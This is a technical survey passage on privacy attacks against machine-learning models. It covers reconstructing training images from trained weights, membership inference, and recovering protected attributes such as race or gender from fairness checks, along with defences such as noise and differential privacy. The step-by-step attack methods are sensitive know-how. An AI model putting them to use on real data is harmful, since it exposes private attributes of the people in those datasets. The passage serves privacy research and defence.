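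The first four rows come from the two papers by Buzaglo and colleagues and count images with an SSIM above 0.4. The last row is based on visual similarity.

The fourth row shows that having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee that the attack will recover most of the images. That network has about 132 million parameters, each giving one equation, while its training images and their multipliers make up about 15 million unknowns. The attack recovered only about 1% of the images, despite having more than eight equations per unknown.

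Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) note in *ImpMIA* that these reconstruction attacks are still limited to training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly to fully connected networks. Buzaglo and colleagues did not test networks with skip connections or training with augmentation, which randomly alters images. Oz and colleagues left open what happens when a developer fine-tunes the whole pretrained model rather than just a classifier on top of it.

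### Building a false dataset that fits

Refael and colleagues argue that an attacker without a prior cannot tell which of many possible datasets is the true one. They start from any dataset that fits the weights and change it in two ways.

As in the earlier linear example, merging replaces two examples that share a label and activate the same neurons with their average, weighted by their multipliers. The merged example's multiplier is the sum of the two original multipliers.

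Splitting replaces one example x with two points on opposite sides of it, x + αv and x − βv, where v is any direction. It divides the multiplier of x between them in the ratio β to α, so that their weighted average is x. Both points must have the same label as x and activate the same neurons.

In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, the two points can be arbitrarily far apart. Suppose its inputs have a third value that is always zero in the training data. The examples are then (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the neurons' weights are (0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Splitting the first example along the third axis gives (2, 0, 100) and (2, 0, −100), each with half the original multiplier. Both neurons give the third value zero weight, so both points produce the same output as the original, and their third values cancel in the stationarity condition. All four KKT conditions hold, and they would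 hold with any number in place of 100.

Refael and colleagues prove a general version of this example. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has reached an exact KKT point and its training examples do not span the whole input space. Then, for any distance r, some other dataset also satisfies the KKT conditions, even though each of its points is more than r away from every training example. All the false points lie on the margin, so knowing the size of the margin would not help the attacker.

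Any training set with fewer records than input values per record meets the spanning condition. This includes the set of 500 CIFAR-10 images used to train the networks, since each image has 3,072 values.

However, an attacker can rule out the false points in this example with a very mild prior. At a KKT point, the first-layer weights are weighted sums of training inputs, so they are zero in any direction where every training input is zero. An attacker who assumes the converse, that the inputs are zero wherever these weights are, recovers (2, 0, 0) from both false points. Tansley and colleagues similarly narrow the search using the change in first-layer weights during training.

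This does not rule out false datasets within the directions the data use. The same example can also split along the first axis into (3, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), which have outputs of 1.5 and 0.5. The second point violates the margin condition, which the attack doesn't check.

The split points can move only a limited distance before one of them switches a neuron on or off. A second theorem gives a distance over which splitting is always possible. This distance is larger when the data vary little in the chosen direction and smaller when the example lies close to a neuron's switching boundary. A network with thousands of neurons has many such boundaries, so the distance may be very small for data that fill the input space.

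### Testing the attack without a prior

In their first experiment, Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, in 784 dimensions, then started the attack from candidates at various distances from the origin. The further the starting distance was from 1, the further the best reconstructions were from the training data. The final value of the attacker's objective was between 330 and 332 in every run, so the attacker could not have used it to choose the best run.

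The theorems, however, concern datasets that bring the objective to zero or close to it. The experiment doesn't show that the searches found such datasets, because they may have stopped in local minima. Fitting the multipliers to the true inputs, as in the earlier check, would settle this. If the resulting objective was far below 330, that would mean the search had stalled and a better optimiser might succeed.

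The second experiment used Haim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack, but added a constant to every pixel before training. The reconstructions kept only vague features of a few training images when the shift was 0.5, and failed completely when it was 5. Many reconstructions looked like averages of several images, as expected if merging occurred.

Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the data by a secret amount as a defence. The shift would be hard to keep secret in a published model, because users must apply it to their own inputs. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker might infer the data's range from the model itself. Most image models come with public instructions for scaling pixels, and Haim and colleagues used this information as their prior, so their successful reconstructions are compatible with the theorem.

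The clusters that Oz and colleagues found are also evidence that false datasets are harder to reach than the true one. Otherwise, runs with different settings should rarely have agreed on candidates close to real training examples. But agreement doesn't prove that a candidate is a real example, since many runs could also converge on a blend of two examples.

### Does longer training protect the data?

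Refael and colleagues conclude that longer training makes a network less vulnerable, because it brings the weights closer to a KKT point. In practice, the weights satisfy the stationarity condition only up to some error, which limits how far the theorem allows a false point to move in an unused direction. This limit disappears as the error approaches zero.

This shows that false datasets can lie further away after longer training, but not that a search is more likely to end at one. Neither experiment above varied the length of training.

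When Oz and colleagues varied how long they trained a classifier on food photographs, the number of training embeddings they could recover rose after about 1,000 iterations and levelled off at about 2,000, while test accuracy kept improving until 10,000. They used weight decay and tried many starting scales for the candidates, which gave the search a better chance of starting in the right range. Haim and colleagues had found about the same reconstruction quality after 10,000 steps as after a million. Developers should therefore not count on extra training to protect against reconstruction.

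### When the answer is unique

Merging training inputs works because ReLU is linear as long as the same neurons stay active. Suppose a neuron with weight 1 has two training inputs, 1 and 3, with equal multipliers. Under ReLU, they contribute 1 + 3 = 4 to the stationarity condition, the same as their average, 2, counted twice. If the activation function cubes its input instead, the derivative with respect to the weight is proportional to x³. The two inputs then contribute 1 + 27 = 28, while their average counted twice contributes 16, so the merged dataset no longer satisfies the condition.

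Shen and colleagues prove that the margin examples can be identified when the activation is a cubic or higher power. Their proof assumes that the inputs are linearly independent and have length 1, and that the neurons' weights are varied enough to determine a certain polynomial. For a cubic activation and d input values, the condition on the weights requires at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons. A table with 10 columns would need 55 neurons, but CIFAR-10 images would need 4.7 million, and the networks that researchers have attacked have 1,000 per layer.

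The assumptions also imply that the margin examples span the whole input space, because the weights are sums of these examples and can only be varied enough if they span that space. Linearly independent examples can do that only if there are exactly d of them. The first theorem by Refael and colleagues covers data that do not span the space, so the two theorems would not overlap even if they used the same activation function.

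Tansley and colleagues give a guarantee for random-features models trained with squared loss. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability the attack reconstructs every training example with an error smaller than the smallest distance between any two training examples. The guarantee assumes that the attacker knows the initial and final weights, the number of examples and the length that all inputs share, and finds the exact minimum of the reconstruction objective. The activation function must also be bounded and curved, which excludes ReLU.

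The required width grows in proportion to the dimension of the data, or of the subspace that contains them. It also grows at least with the fourth power of the number of examples, because the bound contains the fourth power of the sum of the coefficients divided by the smallest one, and that ratio is at least the number of examples. Going from 10 examples to 100 therefore multiplies the required width by at least 10,000. In practice, reconstruction also worked on much narrower networks. Tansley and colleagues obtained reasonable reconstructions of CIFAR-10 training sets of up to 100 images from ReLU networks with two to five layers, which their theorem does not cover.

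*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* gives a lower threshold, of the order of the number of examples times their dimension, but its theorem makes the stronger assumption that the attacker knows the whole space spanned by the training examples' features. A trained model reveals only one vector in that space. The proof that the attacker recovers every example, with no duplicates, covers only the case of two training examples.

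| | Refael and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Tansley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Two layers, ReLU | Two layers, cubic or higher power | Random first layer, bounded curved activation |
| Weights the attacker knows | Final | Final | Initial and final |
| Knowledge of the inputs | None | Length is 1 | Common length and number |
| Data | Do not span the input space | Linearly independent, and span it | Any distinct points of equal length |
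| Conclusion | Infinitely many datasets fit | Margin examples are unique | All examples approximately recoverable |

The theorems do not conflict, because the positive results assume a known input length, which is the kind of prior that Refael and colleagues say an attacker needs. In the three-value example, a known length of 2 would rule out (2, 0, 100). None of the theorems settles the case that matters most in practice, a deep ReLU network whose inputs have a known range but varying lengths.

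Even a unique answer may be hard to find. Shen and colleagues therefore developed sample splitting, which replaces a stuck candidate with two nearby ones, each with half its multiplier, when moving them apart would lower the objective. Refael and colleagues use the same operation to build false datasets, but here it helps the search continue. In a test with the wide-network attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images, splitting improved 21 of the 25 reconstructions that the researchers selected for comparison, though poor reconstructions changed little.

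Another of their tests supports the concern about false solutions. When they ran the original attack on a network trained on 500 images, the reconstructions improved at first and then got worse even though the objective kept falling, so an attacker who ran the search for as long as possible would have ended with worse images.

### Scoring records the attacker already has

Golbari and colleagues use the same stationarity condition for membership inference. Their attacker has a pool of candidate records that includes at least part of the training set, and wants to know which ones were used in training. Because the attacker knows the inputs and can compute every derivative, the condition becomes a system of linear equations in the multipliers, with one unknown per record instead of one per pixel. If the derivatives are linearly independent, only one set of multipliers can solve the system.

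In the original network with two inputs and two neurons, suppose the pool contains the training examples (2, 0) and (0, 1) and the false point (0.4, −0.8). The first neuron's weights are (0.71, 0). Only the false point would contribute to the second weight, which is zero, so the false point's multiplier must be zero. Merged and split points are now a problem only if they are in the pool.

This simpler task is feasible on much larger models. Golbari and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks trained on 25,000 images, using pools of 80,000 candidates. They compared their attack with LiRA, a leading black-box method that trains hundreds of imitation models. The table gives the share of training images each attack identified when it wrongly flagged 0.01% of the other images.

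| Data | ImpMIA | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 5.3% | 2.3% |

For CIFAR-10, this means about 690 correct identifications and five or six false ones. The low shares are consistent with the theory, in which examples away from the margin have a multiplier of zero.

In these tests, LiRA's imitation models used the wrong training settings. When the attacker knew the settings and the proportion of members, and all candidates came from the same source, LiRA did better on CINIC-10, with 7.6% against 3.7%.

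ImpMIA reached an AUC of 0.81 on CIFAR-10, but most non-members in the pool came from a different image collection, so someone who could tell the two collections apart would reach about 0.95 without using the model. Its results at very low false-positive rates are stronger evidence, because it still identified 3.7% of members on CINIC-10 when all the candidates came from the same source.

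## Inferring protected attributes from repeated fairness checks

Checking whether a model is fair requires the protected attribute, so the result depends on private data. A single result usually reveals little about any one person. But someone who can request checks on many models may be able to combine the results and recover the attribute for everyone in the dataset, without seeing any gradients or weights that depend on it.

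### Who asks and who answers

This risk arises when a model's developers are not allowed to see the protected attribute. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2023), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, give the example of finance, where institutions cannot ask about an applicant's race when deciding on credit but must still prove that their decisions don't discriminate. These institutions often separate the model developers from a compliance team. The compliance team has the full dataset, while the developers have only the permitted columns and can ask the team how fair a model is on a test dataset. The people at risk are those in the test dataset, whether or not the model was trained on their data.

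In another arrangement, an outside party holds the protected attribute of the training records and helps a learner build a fair model. The party answers only yes or no, which reveals less than the numerical results a compliance team might report.

### Yes-or-no replies about random models

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection*, proposed the following procedure:

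1. The learner generates many models with random parameters and sends their predictions for the training records to the holder of the protected attribute.
2. The holder computes the covariance between each model's predictions and the attribute, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The holder then tells the learner which models have a covariance within a tolerance τ.
3. The learner builds the final model as a weighted sum of the accepted models, with weights that fit the labels.

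For yes-or-no predictions, the covariance equals the statistical parity gap multiplied by the shares of the two groups, so zero covariance means exact parity. The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances, so a combination of fair models stays approximately fair.

The holder never sends the attribute itself, but *Inference Attack and Defense on the Distributed Private Fair Machine Learning Framework* (Hu and Lan, 2020) showed that the replies reveal information about it. The attacker is the learner, who knows τ and has all the predictions and replies. The learner assigns each person a 0 or a 1 using an integer program, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. Here, the inequalities require the covariance to be at most τ for every accepted model and above τ for every rejected one. The program has no other criterion, so it can return any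 column that fits.

Suppose there are four people, and the learner knows that two of them are women (a = 1). A model approves only the first two people. Its covariance with a is 0.25 if both are women, 0 if one is, and −0.25 if neither is. With τ = 0.1, a single rejection identifies both women, while an acceptance rules out only one of the six possible pairs.

The example uses the 2020 paper's rule, which rejects only large positive covariances. The 2019 rule limits covariance in both directions, so a rejection would leave two possibilities, because swapping the groups changes only the sign of the covariance. The learner could then at best divide people into two groups without knowing which was which.

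Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, note that this learner has a much easier task than an attacker who knows only that the final model meets one fairness constraint. Even so, 300 yes-or-no replies alone cannot always identify the true column for 500 people, because they can distinguish at most 2³⁰⁰ cases and there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible columns.

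### Did the attack beat a simple guess?

Hu and Lan tested the attack on 500 US communities and 1,000 credit-card customers. The hidden attribute was whether more than half of a community's residents were African-American, or whether a customer was highly educated. With 300 models and τ = 0.1, the attack got about 21% of the attributes wrong in both tests.

In a variant that combines several runs, the attacker draws random samples of the replies, solves the integer program for each sample, and takes the majority value for each person. Each run returns an arbitrary column from those that fit, and taking the majority tends to cancel mistakes that differ between runs. The table gives the share of attributes inferred incorrectly.

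| Models | Communities, one run | Communities, combined | Customers, one run | Customers, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.8% | 27.2% | 20.7% | 18.9% |
| 200 | 26.1% | 25.2% | 20.3% | 18.3% |
| 300 | 21.0% | 21.2% | 21.3% | 18.1% |
| 600 | 17.1% | 14.2% | 19.0% | 17.6% |

Hu and Lan do not report how accurate an attacker would be by guessing the majority group for everyone. For the credit data, *Analysis of Trade-offs in Fair Principal Component Analysis Based on Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) lists 5,385 customers with lower education and 24,615 with higher education. If Hu and Lan divided the customers in the same way, guessing "higher" every time would be wrong for only 18% of them. A single run had a higher error rate than this at every number of models, and the best combined result had a slightly lower one.

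The threshold may explain why extra models helped so little. With an 18:82 split and yes-or-no predictions, a covariance of 0.1 corresponds to a parity gap of 0.68. Few random models would have a gap that large, so the holder would accept almost all of them and the replies would carry little information. Hu and Lan suggest instead that 100 models already gave the solver enough constraints.

The results for communities are stronger evidence of a leak, because the error fell steadily as the number of replies grew, while the error from always guessing the majority group would have stayed the same. It is still unclear how much better the attack did than that guess. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), a cut-off of 6% African-American residents divides the communities 52:48. Hu and Lan's cut-off of 50% leaves a smaller minority, so a majority guess may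 also have had a fairly low error.

### Two defences that make the replies inconsistent

Hu and Lan's first defence adds random noise to each covariance before the holder compares it with τ. The second drops the threshold, and the holder instead accepts each model with probability 1/(1 + e^|covariance|). With 300 models, both defences stopped the single-run attack in every trial, because the solver found no column that satisfied all the replies.

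This protection is weaker than it sounds. A few false replies are enough to make the constraints contradict each other, but the other replies still contain information. An attacker could look for the column that contradicts the fewest replies, though Hu and Lan did not test this. Their combined attack avoids some contradictions by using only a sample of the replies at a time. With light noise and 600 models, the single run failed on the credit data, while the combined attack had an error of 15.7%, lower than without noise.

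The lottery hides more because, for yes-or-no predictions, the covariance is never larger than 0.25, so the probability of acceptance always lies between 44% and 50%. The replies are almost as random as coin tosses, but the holder also does little to select fair models. On the community data, the final model's parity gap rose from 0.17 to 0.20 with the lottery and to 0.29 with noise. In a second test, which varied the choice of communities, it rose from 0.18 to about 0.26 with either defence. Neither defence made the model noticeably less accurate.

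### One person's group from one or two numbers

Hamman and colleagues study a compliance team that reports the parity gap itself, which is the approval rate in the group with a = 1 minus the rate in the group with a = 0. They call their attacks Attribute-Reveal.

Suppose the test dataset has six people with a = 1 and four with a = 0, and a developer submits a model that approves only one person. The gap in approval rates is +1/6 if that person is in the group of six and −1/4 if they are in the group of four. The sign reveals the person's group, and the magnitude reveals the size of both groups.

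A model that approves only one person would look suspicious, but two ordinary models that differ only on that person reveal the attribute just as well. Suppose the first approves three of the six people with a = 1 and two of the other four, so its gap is 0. The second makes the same predictions but also approves Kim. If Kim has a = 1, the gap becomes 4/6 − 2/4 = +1/6. Otherwise it becomes 3/6 − 3/4 = −1/4. The signs are reversed if the second model instead rejects someone the first approved, but the paper's formula omits this case.

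A limit on the number of queries therefore does not protect a person whom a developer has singled out.

Reporting only the size of the gap does not solve the problem either. In the example, the developer can still tell 1/6 from 1/4. If both groups had five people, the developer could submit a model that approves only Kim and one other person. The gap would be 2/5 if they belong to the same group and 0 if they don't. By repeating this with Kim and each other person, the developer could sort everyone into two groups. Knowing one person's attribute would then reveal everyone else's.

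Other fairness measures leak in the same way, although equal opportunity exposes only people whose true outcome is favourable, because it ignores everyone else.

### A linear system for everyone

To recover the whole column, the developer gives each person j an unknown value vⱼ, equal to 1/N₁ if the person has a = 1 and −1/N₀ otherwise, where N₁ and N₀ are the group sizes. The gap of a model with predictions h is then

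gap = h(x₁)v₁ + h(x₂)v₂ + … + h(xₙ)vₙ

This is the same kind of equation as in Dinur and Nissim's database attack, with a model in place of the property that selects people. The compliance team adds no error, so n models with linearly independent predictions determine every value exactly. The developer can start from one good model and change a different person's prediction in each copy, which hardly affects accuracy. But this takes about 1,000 queries for a dataset of 1,000 people.

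### Fewer queries when one group is small

Suppose only one person in 100 has a = 0. The developer gives everyone a different seven-digit binary code and builds seven models, one for each digit. Each model approves the people whose code has a 1 in that position. Each gap shows whether the person with a = 0 was approved, so the seven replies reveal that person's code.

Compressed sensing extends this idea to larger minorities. It recovers a long list of unknowns from relatively few equations when most of them are zero. The values vⱼ are never zero, but the developer can subtract each one from 1/N₁, which gives 0 for everyone in the larger group and 1/N₁ + 1/N₀ for everyone in the smaller one. With groups of 90 and 10, the list has 90 zeros and 10 entries of 0.11.

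Many lists fit the replies, so the developer uses linear programming to find the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. This is usually the correct list if the models' predictions vary randomly enough. The number of queries grows in proportion to N₀ log(n/N₀), so identifying the smallest minorities takes the fewest queries.

The published algorithm for the attack subtracts in the wrong order. Implemented as written, it would make the recovered entries negative and assign everyone to the larger group.

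Models with purely random predictions would be useless as products and easy to notice, so Hamman and colleagues start from a model that outputs probabilities and add a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each output. In their test on the Adult census data, 40 such models had an average accuracy of 86%. The protected attribute was race, and the test included only Black and White people, about 10% of whom were Black. The scores are balanced accuracies, so 50% is no better than guessing.

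| People in the test dataset | Queries | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 63% |
| 100 | 40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100% |

Full recovery therefore took 40% as many queries as there were people. It took 800 queries for 1,000 people in a test on German credit data, where the protected attribute was gender and the groups had 690 and 310 people.

The attack requires exact fairness gaps, and the developer must be able to adjust each person's output slightly. If the compliance team first converted probabilities into approvals and rejections, small adjustments would affect the gap only for people near the cut-off, although the developer could still reverse individual decisions. The developer must also know whose records are in the test dataset. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that a compliance team might use a different dataset, but warn that it may not represent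 the population well.

### Attribute-Conceal

Hamman and colleagues' defence, Attribute-Conceal, adds noise to each reported gap to give differential privacy for each person's protected attribute. They compare it with the standard Laplace mechanism, which scales its noise to the global sensitivity, the largest change that one person's attribute could cause in any possible dataset. For the parity gap, this is about 0.5, which can occur when a group has only two people and one of them moves to the other group.

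Most datasets are far from this worst case. With groups of 896 and 104, one person can change the gap by at most 0.011. The team could scale the noise to that number, but the amount of noise would then reveal something about the group sizes.

Smooth sensitivity avoids this by also considering other datasets. For each dataset, it multiplies the largest possible change by e^(−βd), where d is the number of people whose attribute differs from the real dataset. The smooth sensitivity is the largest of these products. Moving one person to the other group then changes the noise level by at most a factor of e^β. Attribute-Conceal multiplies the smooth sensitivity by 6/ε and draws noise of that scale from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces extreme values.

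For a single query at ε = 5 and groups of 896 and 104, the formulas give a median error of 0.013 for Attribute-Conceal and 0.07 for the Laplace mechanism. With groups of 90 and 10, the medians are 0.13 and 0.07, so the Laplace mechanism is more accurate. Smooth sensitivity has an advantage only when the smaller group is large enough.

The published results on Adult favour Attribute-Conceal much more strongly. Leakage is again balanced accuracy.

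| People and queries | ε | Average error, Attribute-Conceal | Average error, Laplace | Leakage, Attribute-Conceal | Leakage, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 40 queries | 5 | 0.078 | 0.660 | 55% | 57% |
| 100 people, 40 queries | 10 | 0.012 | 0.237 | 49% | 43% |
| 100 people, 40 queries | 100 | 0.0007 | 0.028 | 67% | 47% |
| 1,000 people, 400 queries | 5 | 0.140 | 0.893 | 52% | 49% |
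| 1,000 people, 400 queries | 10 | 0.042 | 0.216 | 52% | 52% |
| 1,000 people, 400 queries | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.054 | 55% | 49% |

At ε = 5 and ε = 10, leakage is close to 50% for both methods. The differences between the methods mean little in the smaller test, where each of the roughly ten Black people accounts for about 5 percentage points. At ε = 100 with 40 queries, Attribute-Conceal was more accurate but leaked more, 67% against 47%. The formal guarantee provides no practical protection at that setting, because it allows one person's attribute to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 10⁴³.

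The reported errors are also far smaller than the published formula implies. Both mechanisms must add more noise to every reply as the number of queries grows. For 40 queries at ε = 100, with ten people in the smaller group, the formula gives Attribute-Conceal a median error of about 0.27 per reply, nearly 400 times the reported average of 0.0007. The Laplace formula gives a median of 0.14, so Attribute-Conceal should have been less accurate than the Laplace mechanism. A compliance team should calculate the noise for its own group sizes and number of queries instead of relying on these results.

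In Hamman and colleagues' simulations, leakage and average error were both higher for smaller groups. With 1,000 people and ε = 100, leakage was 71% and average error was 0.083 when the smaller group had ten members, compared with 56% and 0.031 when it had 100.

On the German credit data, the noise prevented full recovery even at ε = 1,000, where 800 queries revealed 657 of the 1,000 attributes. Hamman and colleagues compare such counts with the 500 correct guesses expected from coin tosses, but guessing "male" for everyone would get 690 right.

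### One noisy release instead of many replies

A compliance team could keep leakage from accumulating by releasing one protected dataset instead of answering each query. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes this for outside audits. The platform creates a differentially private set of synthetic or anonymised records, and the auditor calculates any fairness measure from it. Further calculations on the released records cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, so the auditor can run as many as it wants.

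The results are useful only if the released records preserve the differences between groups. *Access Denied* (2025) warns against using synthetic data for fairness evaluations, especially without documentation and guarantees of validity. It found that differentially private counts of correct and incorrect predictions worked better, generally giving parity measures accurate enough to keep auditors from misreading them.

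Noise can also make it harder to hold a company to account. Meta adds noise to the figures it reports to the outside reviewer of its system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) argues that this makes the figures harder to verify, and that Meta has not clearly explained which privacy threat requires it. If an outside researcher finds a disparity, the company can attribute it to the noise.

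## Improving guesses of protected attributes with one known fairness constraint

A public statement that a model is fair can help an attacker who already has a rough guess of everyone's protected attribute, though it reveals much less than hundreds of answers from a compliance team. In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, Ferry and colleagues check such a guess against the statement. The model is fair on the true attributes, so if it looks unfair on the guessed ones, some of the guesses must be wrong. The attacker then makes the smallest change to the guesses that makes the model look fair.

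### The integer program

The attacker knows every column of the training data except the protected attribute, the model's prediction for each person, and the fairness condition with its tolerance τ. For person i, let ŷᵢ be the prediction, âᵢ the first guess (0 or 1), cᵢ the cost of changing that guess, and a*ᵢ the corrected guess. Costs are higher where the attacker is more confident. If r is the share of all N people with a positive prediction, the correction for statistical parity is

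minimise Σ cᵢ |a*ᵢ − âᵢ|

subject to

|r − Σ ŷᵢa*ᵢ / Σ a*ᵢ| ≤ τ

|r − Σ ŷᵢ(1 − a*ᵢ) / Σ (1 − a*ᵢ)| ≤ τ

0 < Σ a*ᵢ < N

The first two constraints keep each group's rate of positive predictions within τ of the overall rate, and the third ensures that neither group is empty. The program adjusts the attribute while the predictions stay fixed, which is the reverse of fair training.

Here τ limits each group's distance from the overall rate, not the gap between the groups. If the larger group makes up a share w of the people, the largest distance is w times the gap. With groups of equal size, τ = 0.1 therefore permits a gap of up to 0.2. Ferry (2023) explains this choice in *Addressing Interpretability Fairness & Privacy in Machine Learning Through Combinatorial Optimization Methods*. The overall rate r is known, so multiplying each constraint by the size of its group makes it linear in the unknowns.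 Comparing the groups directly would require multiplying two unknown group sizes, which is harder for a solver.

### Ten people, five positive predictions

Suppose a model makes positive predictions for five of ten people. The attacker's first guess puts five people in each group, with four of the positives in group 1 and one in group 0. The positive rate is then 80% in group 1 and 20% in group 0, while the overall rate is 50%.

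Exact parity (τ = 0) requires as many positives as negatives in each group. Group 1 has three more positives than negatives, and each change reduces this difference by at most 1, so the attacker needs three changes. A useful change moves a positive out of group 1 or a negative out of group 0. Four people qualify for each kind of move, and moving any three of these eight people achieves parity, so there are 56 possible corrections.

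The choice between them depends on the confidence scores. Suppose the costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 for the positives in group 1, and 0.15, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 for the negatives in group 0.

| Positives moved out of group 1 | Negatives moved out of group 0 | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.45 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.55 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.25 |

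The attacker chooses the second row and changes the three people with the lowest costs.

With τ = 0.1, each group's positive rate may lie between 40% and 60%, and two changes are enough. One must move a positive out of group 1 and the other must move a negative into it, which gives rates of 60% and 40%. Moving two positives out would leave group 1 with two positives and one negative, a rate of 67%. The smallest total penalty for a valid pair is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25.

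The true column also satisfies the fairness condition, so if parity is exact, at least three of the ten first guesses must be wrong. The condition does not show which ones. Changing three guesses improves accuracy only if at least two of the changes are right.

### From 2^N assignments to four counts

The fairness constraints depend only on how many positives and negatives each group contains, so Ferry and colleagues sort people into four sets by first guess and prediction, then search only for how many guesses to change in each set. A direct search would consider 2^N columns, one for each way of assigning N people to two groups.

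Within a set, the attacker changes the people with the lowest costs first. The program sorts the costs and stores running totals, so it can find the cost of changing any number of people with a single lookup. For the positives in group 1 above, the totals are 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.9. The sets contain 4, 1, 1 and 4 people, so there are 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100 combinations of counts, compared with 1,024 columns. In general, the number of combinations grows at most in proportion to N⁴.

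Both searches have the same minimum cost. If a column changes one person but leaves someone with a lower cost in the same set unchanged, swapping the two reduces the total cost and keeps all the counts the same, so the new column still satisfies the constraints. The best column therefore changes the people with the lowest costs in each set, and the smaller search includes it. Conversely, every combination of counts corresponds to a column with the same cost.

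The two programs have the same set of optimal solutions only if no two people in a set have equal costs, although Ferry and colleagues' theorem states the result without this condition. If all ten people had the same cost, the full program would have 56 optimal columns and the smaller one only four optimal combinations of counts. Ferry and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal correction may not be unique, and say that their experiments used whichever one the solver returned.

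The same program handles conditions that apply only to people with a particular true outcome. For equal opportunity, the attacker runs it on people whose true outcome is positive. Predictive equality requires equal rates of positive predictions among people whose true outcome is negative, so the attacker runs the program on them instead. Equalized odds combines the two conditions, so the attacker runs the program separately on each set of people. The program uses four counts for an attribute with two values and 40 for an attribute with five. Ferry and colleagues tested only attributes with two values.

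### Turning confidence into costs

A classifier's confidence in a two-way guess lies between 0.5 and 1. If the attacker used this confidence directly as the penalty for changing a guess, changing one completely certain guess would add a penalty of 1, while changing two guesses with confidence 0.51 would add 1.02, so the program would change the certain guess. Ferry and colleagues therefore rescale the scores and raise them to a power, which they choose by testing the correction on some of the attacker's own data. In preliminary experiments, they found no significant benefit from learning the conversion from confidence to penalty instead.

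Another option is to penalize each changed guess by log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the guess is right. If the guesses are independent, changing one multiplies the probability of the whole column by (1 − q)/q, so the correction with the smallest total penalty gives the most probable column that meets the fairness condition. The penalty is 0.04 at q = 0.51, 1.1 at 0.75 and 4.6 at 0.99. This works well only if the probabilities are accurate.

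### Three datasets and two attackers

Ferry and colleagues used three datasets:

- Adult has 45,222 people from US census data. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the protected attribute is gender.
- ACSPublicCoverage has 98,928 Texans under 65 with low incomes. The model predicts whether they have public health insurance, and the attribute is whether they belong to the youngest quarter.
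- ACSIncome has 135,924 Texans and the same prediction task as Adult. The attribute is whether someone is white.

A third of each dataset was used to train the model and a third to test it. The attacker had the last third, including the protected attribute. Both attackers used this third to train a random forest that predicts the attribute. The weaker attacker's forest used the other columns and the true outcomes. The stronger attacker's forest also used the model's predictions, so this attacker already had everything the correction uses except the fairness condition. The weaker attacker's gains from the correction may come partly from the model's predictions, which its forest did not use.

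One of the two fair-learning methods, ExponentiatedGradient, trains a series of classifiers, weighting people differently each time, until the fairness condition holds. Ferry and colleagues ran it with 49 tolerances from 0 to 0.2. The other method, ThresholdOptimizer, takes a trained model and sets a separate cut-off for each group, aiming for exact fairness. Ferry and colleagues repeated every experiment 100 times with different random splits. The correction took less than a second to solve on average.

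### How much the correction adds

The table shows the weaker attacker's accuracy against models from ThresholdOptimizer. The last four columns give the accuracy after a correction that used the named condition.

| Data | First guess | Statistical parity | Predictive equality | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.3% | 81.0% | 83.9% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 86.1% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
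| ACSIncome | 69.0% | 75.6% | 73.6% | 69.3% | 73.7% |

Under statistical parity, the stronger attacker improved from 81.4% to 85.8% on Adult, from 86.0% to 87.5% on ACSPublicCoverage and from 71.5% to 76.4% on ACSIncome. A forest given the predictions therefore does not fully use them.

ExponentiatedGradient gave similar results, with gains of up to 6 percentage points on ACSIncome. The gains shrank as the tolerance grew, because the correction changes nothing when the first guess already satisfies the condition. Ferry and colleagues note that knowing the exact size of the gap, rather than only an upper limit, would help the attacker further.

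Equal opportunity added little in every test. Ferry and colleagues explain that it applies only to people with a positive true outcome, who are a minority in these datasets. Group size cannot be the whole explanation, though. On ACSIncome, the weaker attacker gained 4.6 points from predictive equality and 0.3 from equal opportunity, a 15-fold difference, but predictive equality covers at most about four times as many people. This limit follows from the accuracy of the fair models, which ThresholdOptimizer chose for accuracy and which were right about 80% of the time. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would satisfy equal opportunity exactly, and it would have been more accurate than the chosen models if fewer than a fifth of the people had high incomes. Another likely reason for the small gain is that the first guess already came close to satisfying equal opportunity.

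The ThresholdOptimizer results need a further caution. Ferry and colleagues assume that the model does not use the protected attribute to make predictions, but ThresholdOptimizer does, according to the documentation of Fairlearn, the library that supplied both methods. Its decisions can therefore leak the attribute directly. For example, if the cut-off is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, an approved applicant with a score of 0.45 must be a woman. This leak may explain why the stronger attacker's first guess was 2.5 points better on ACSIncome under statistical parity, while the two attackers did almost equally well against ExponentiatedGradient. The attacker also needs a record of past decisions, because querying the model properly requires supplying the attribute.

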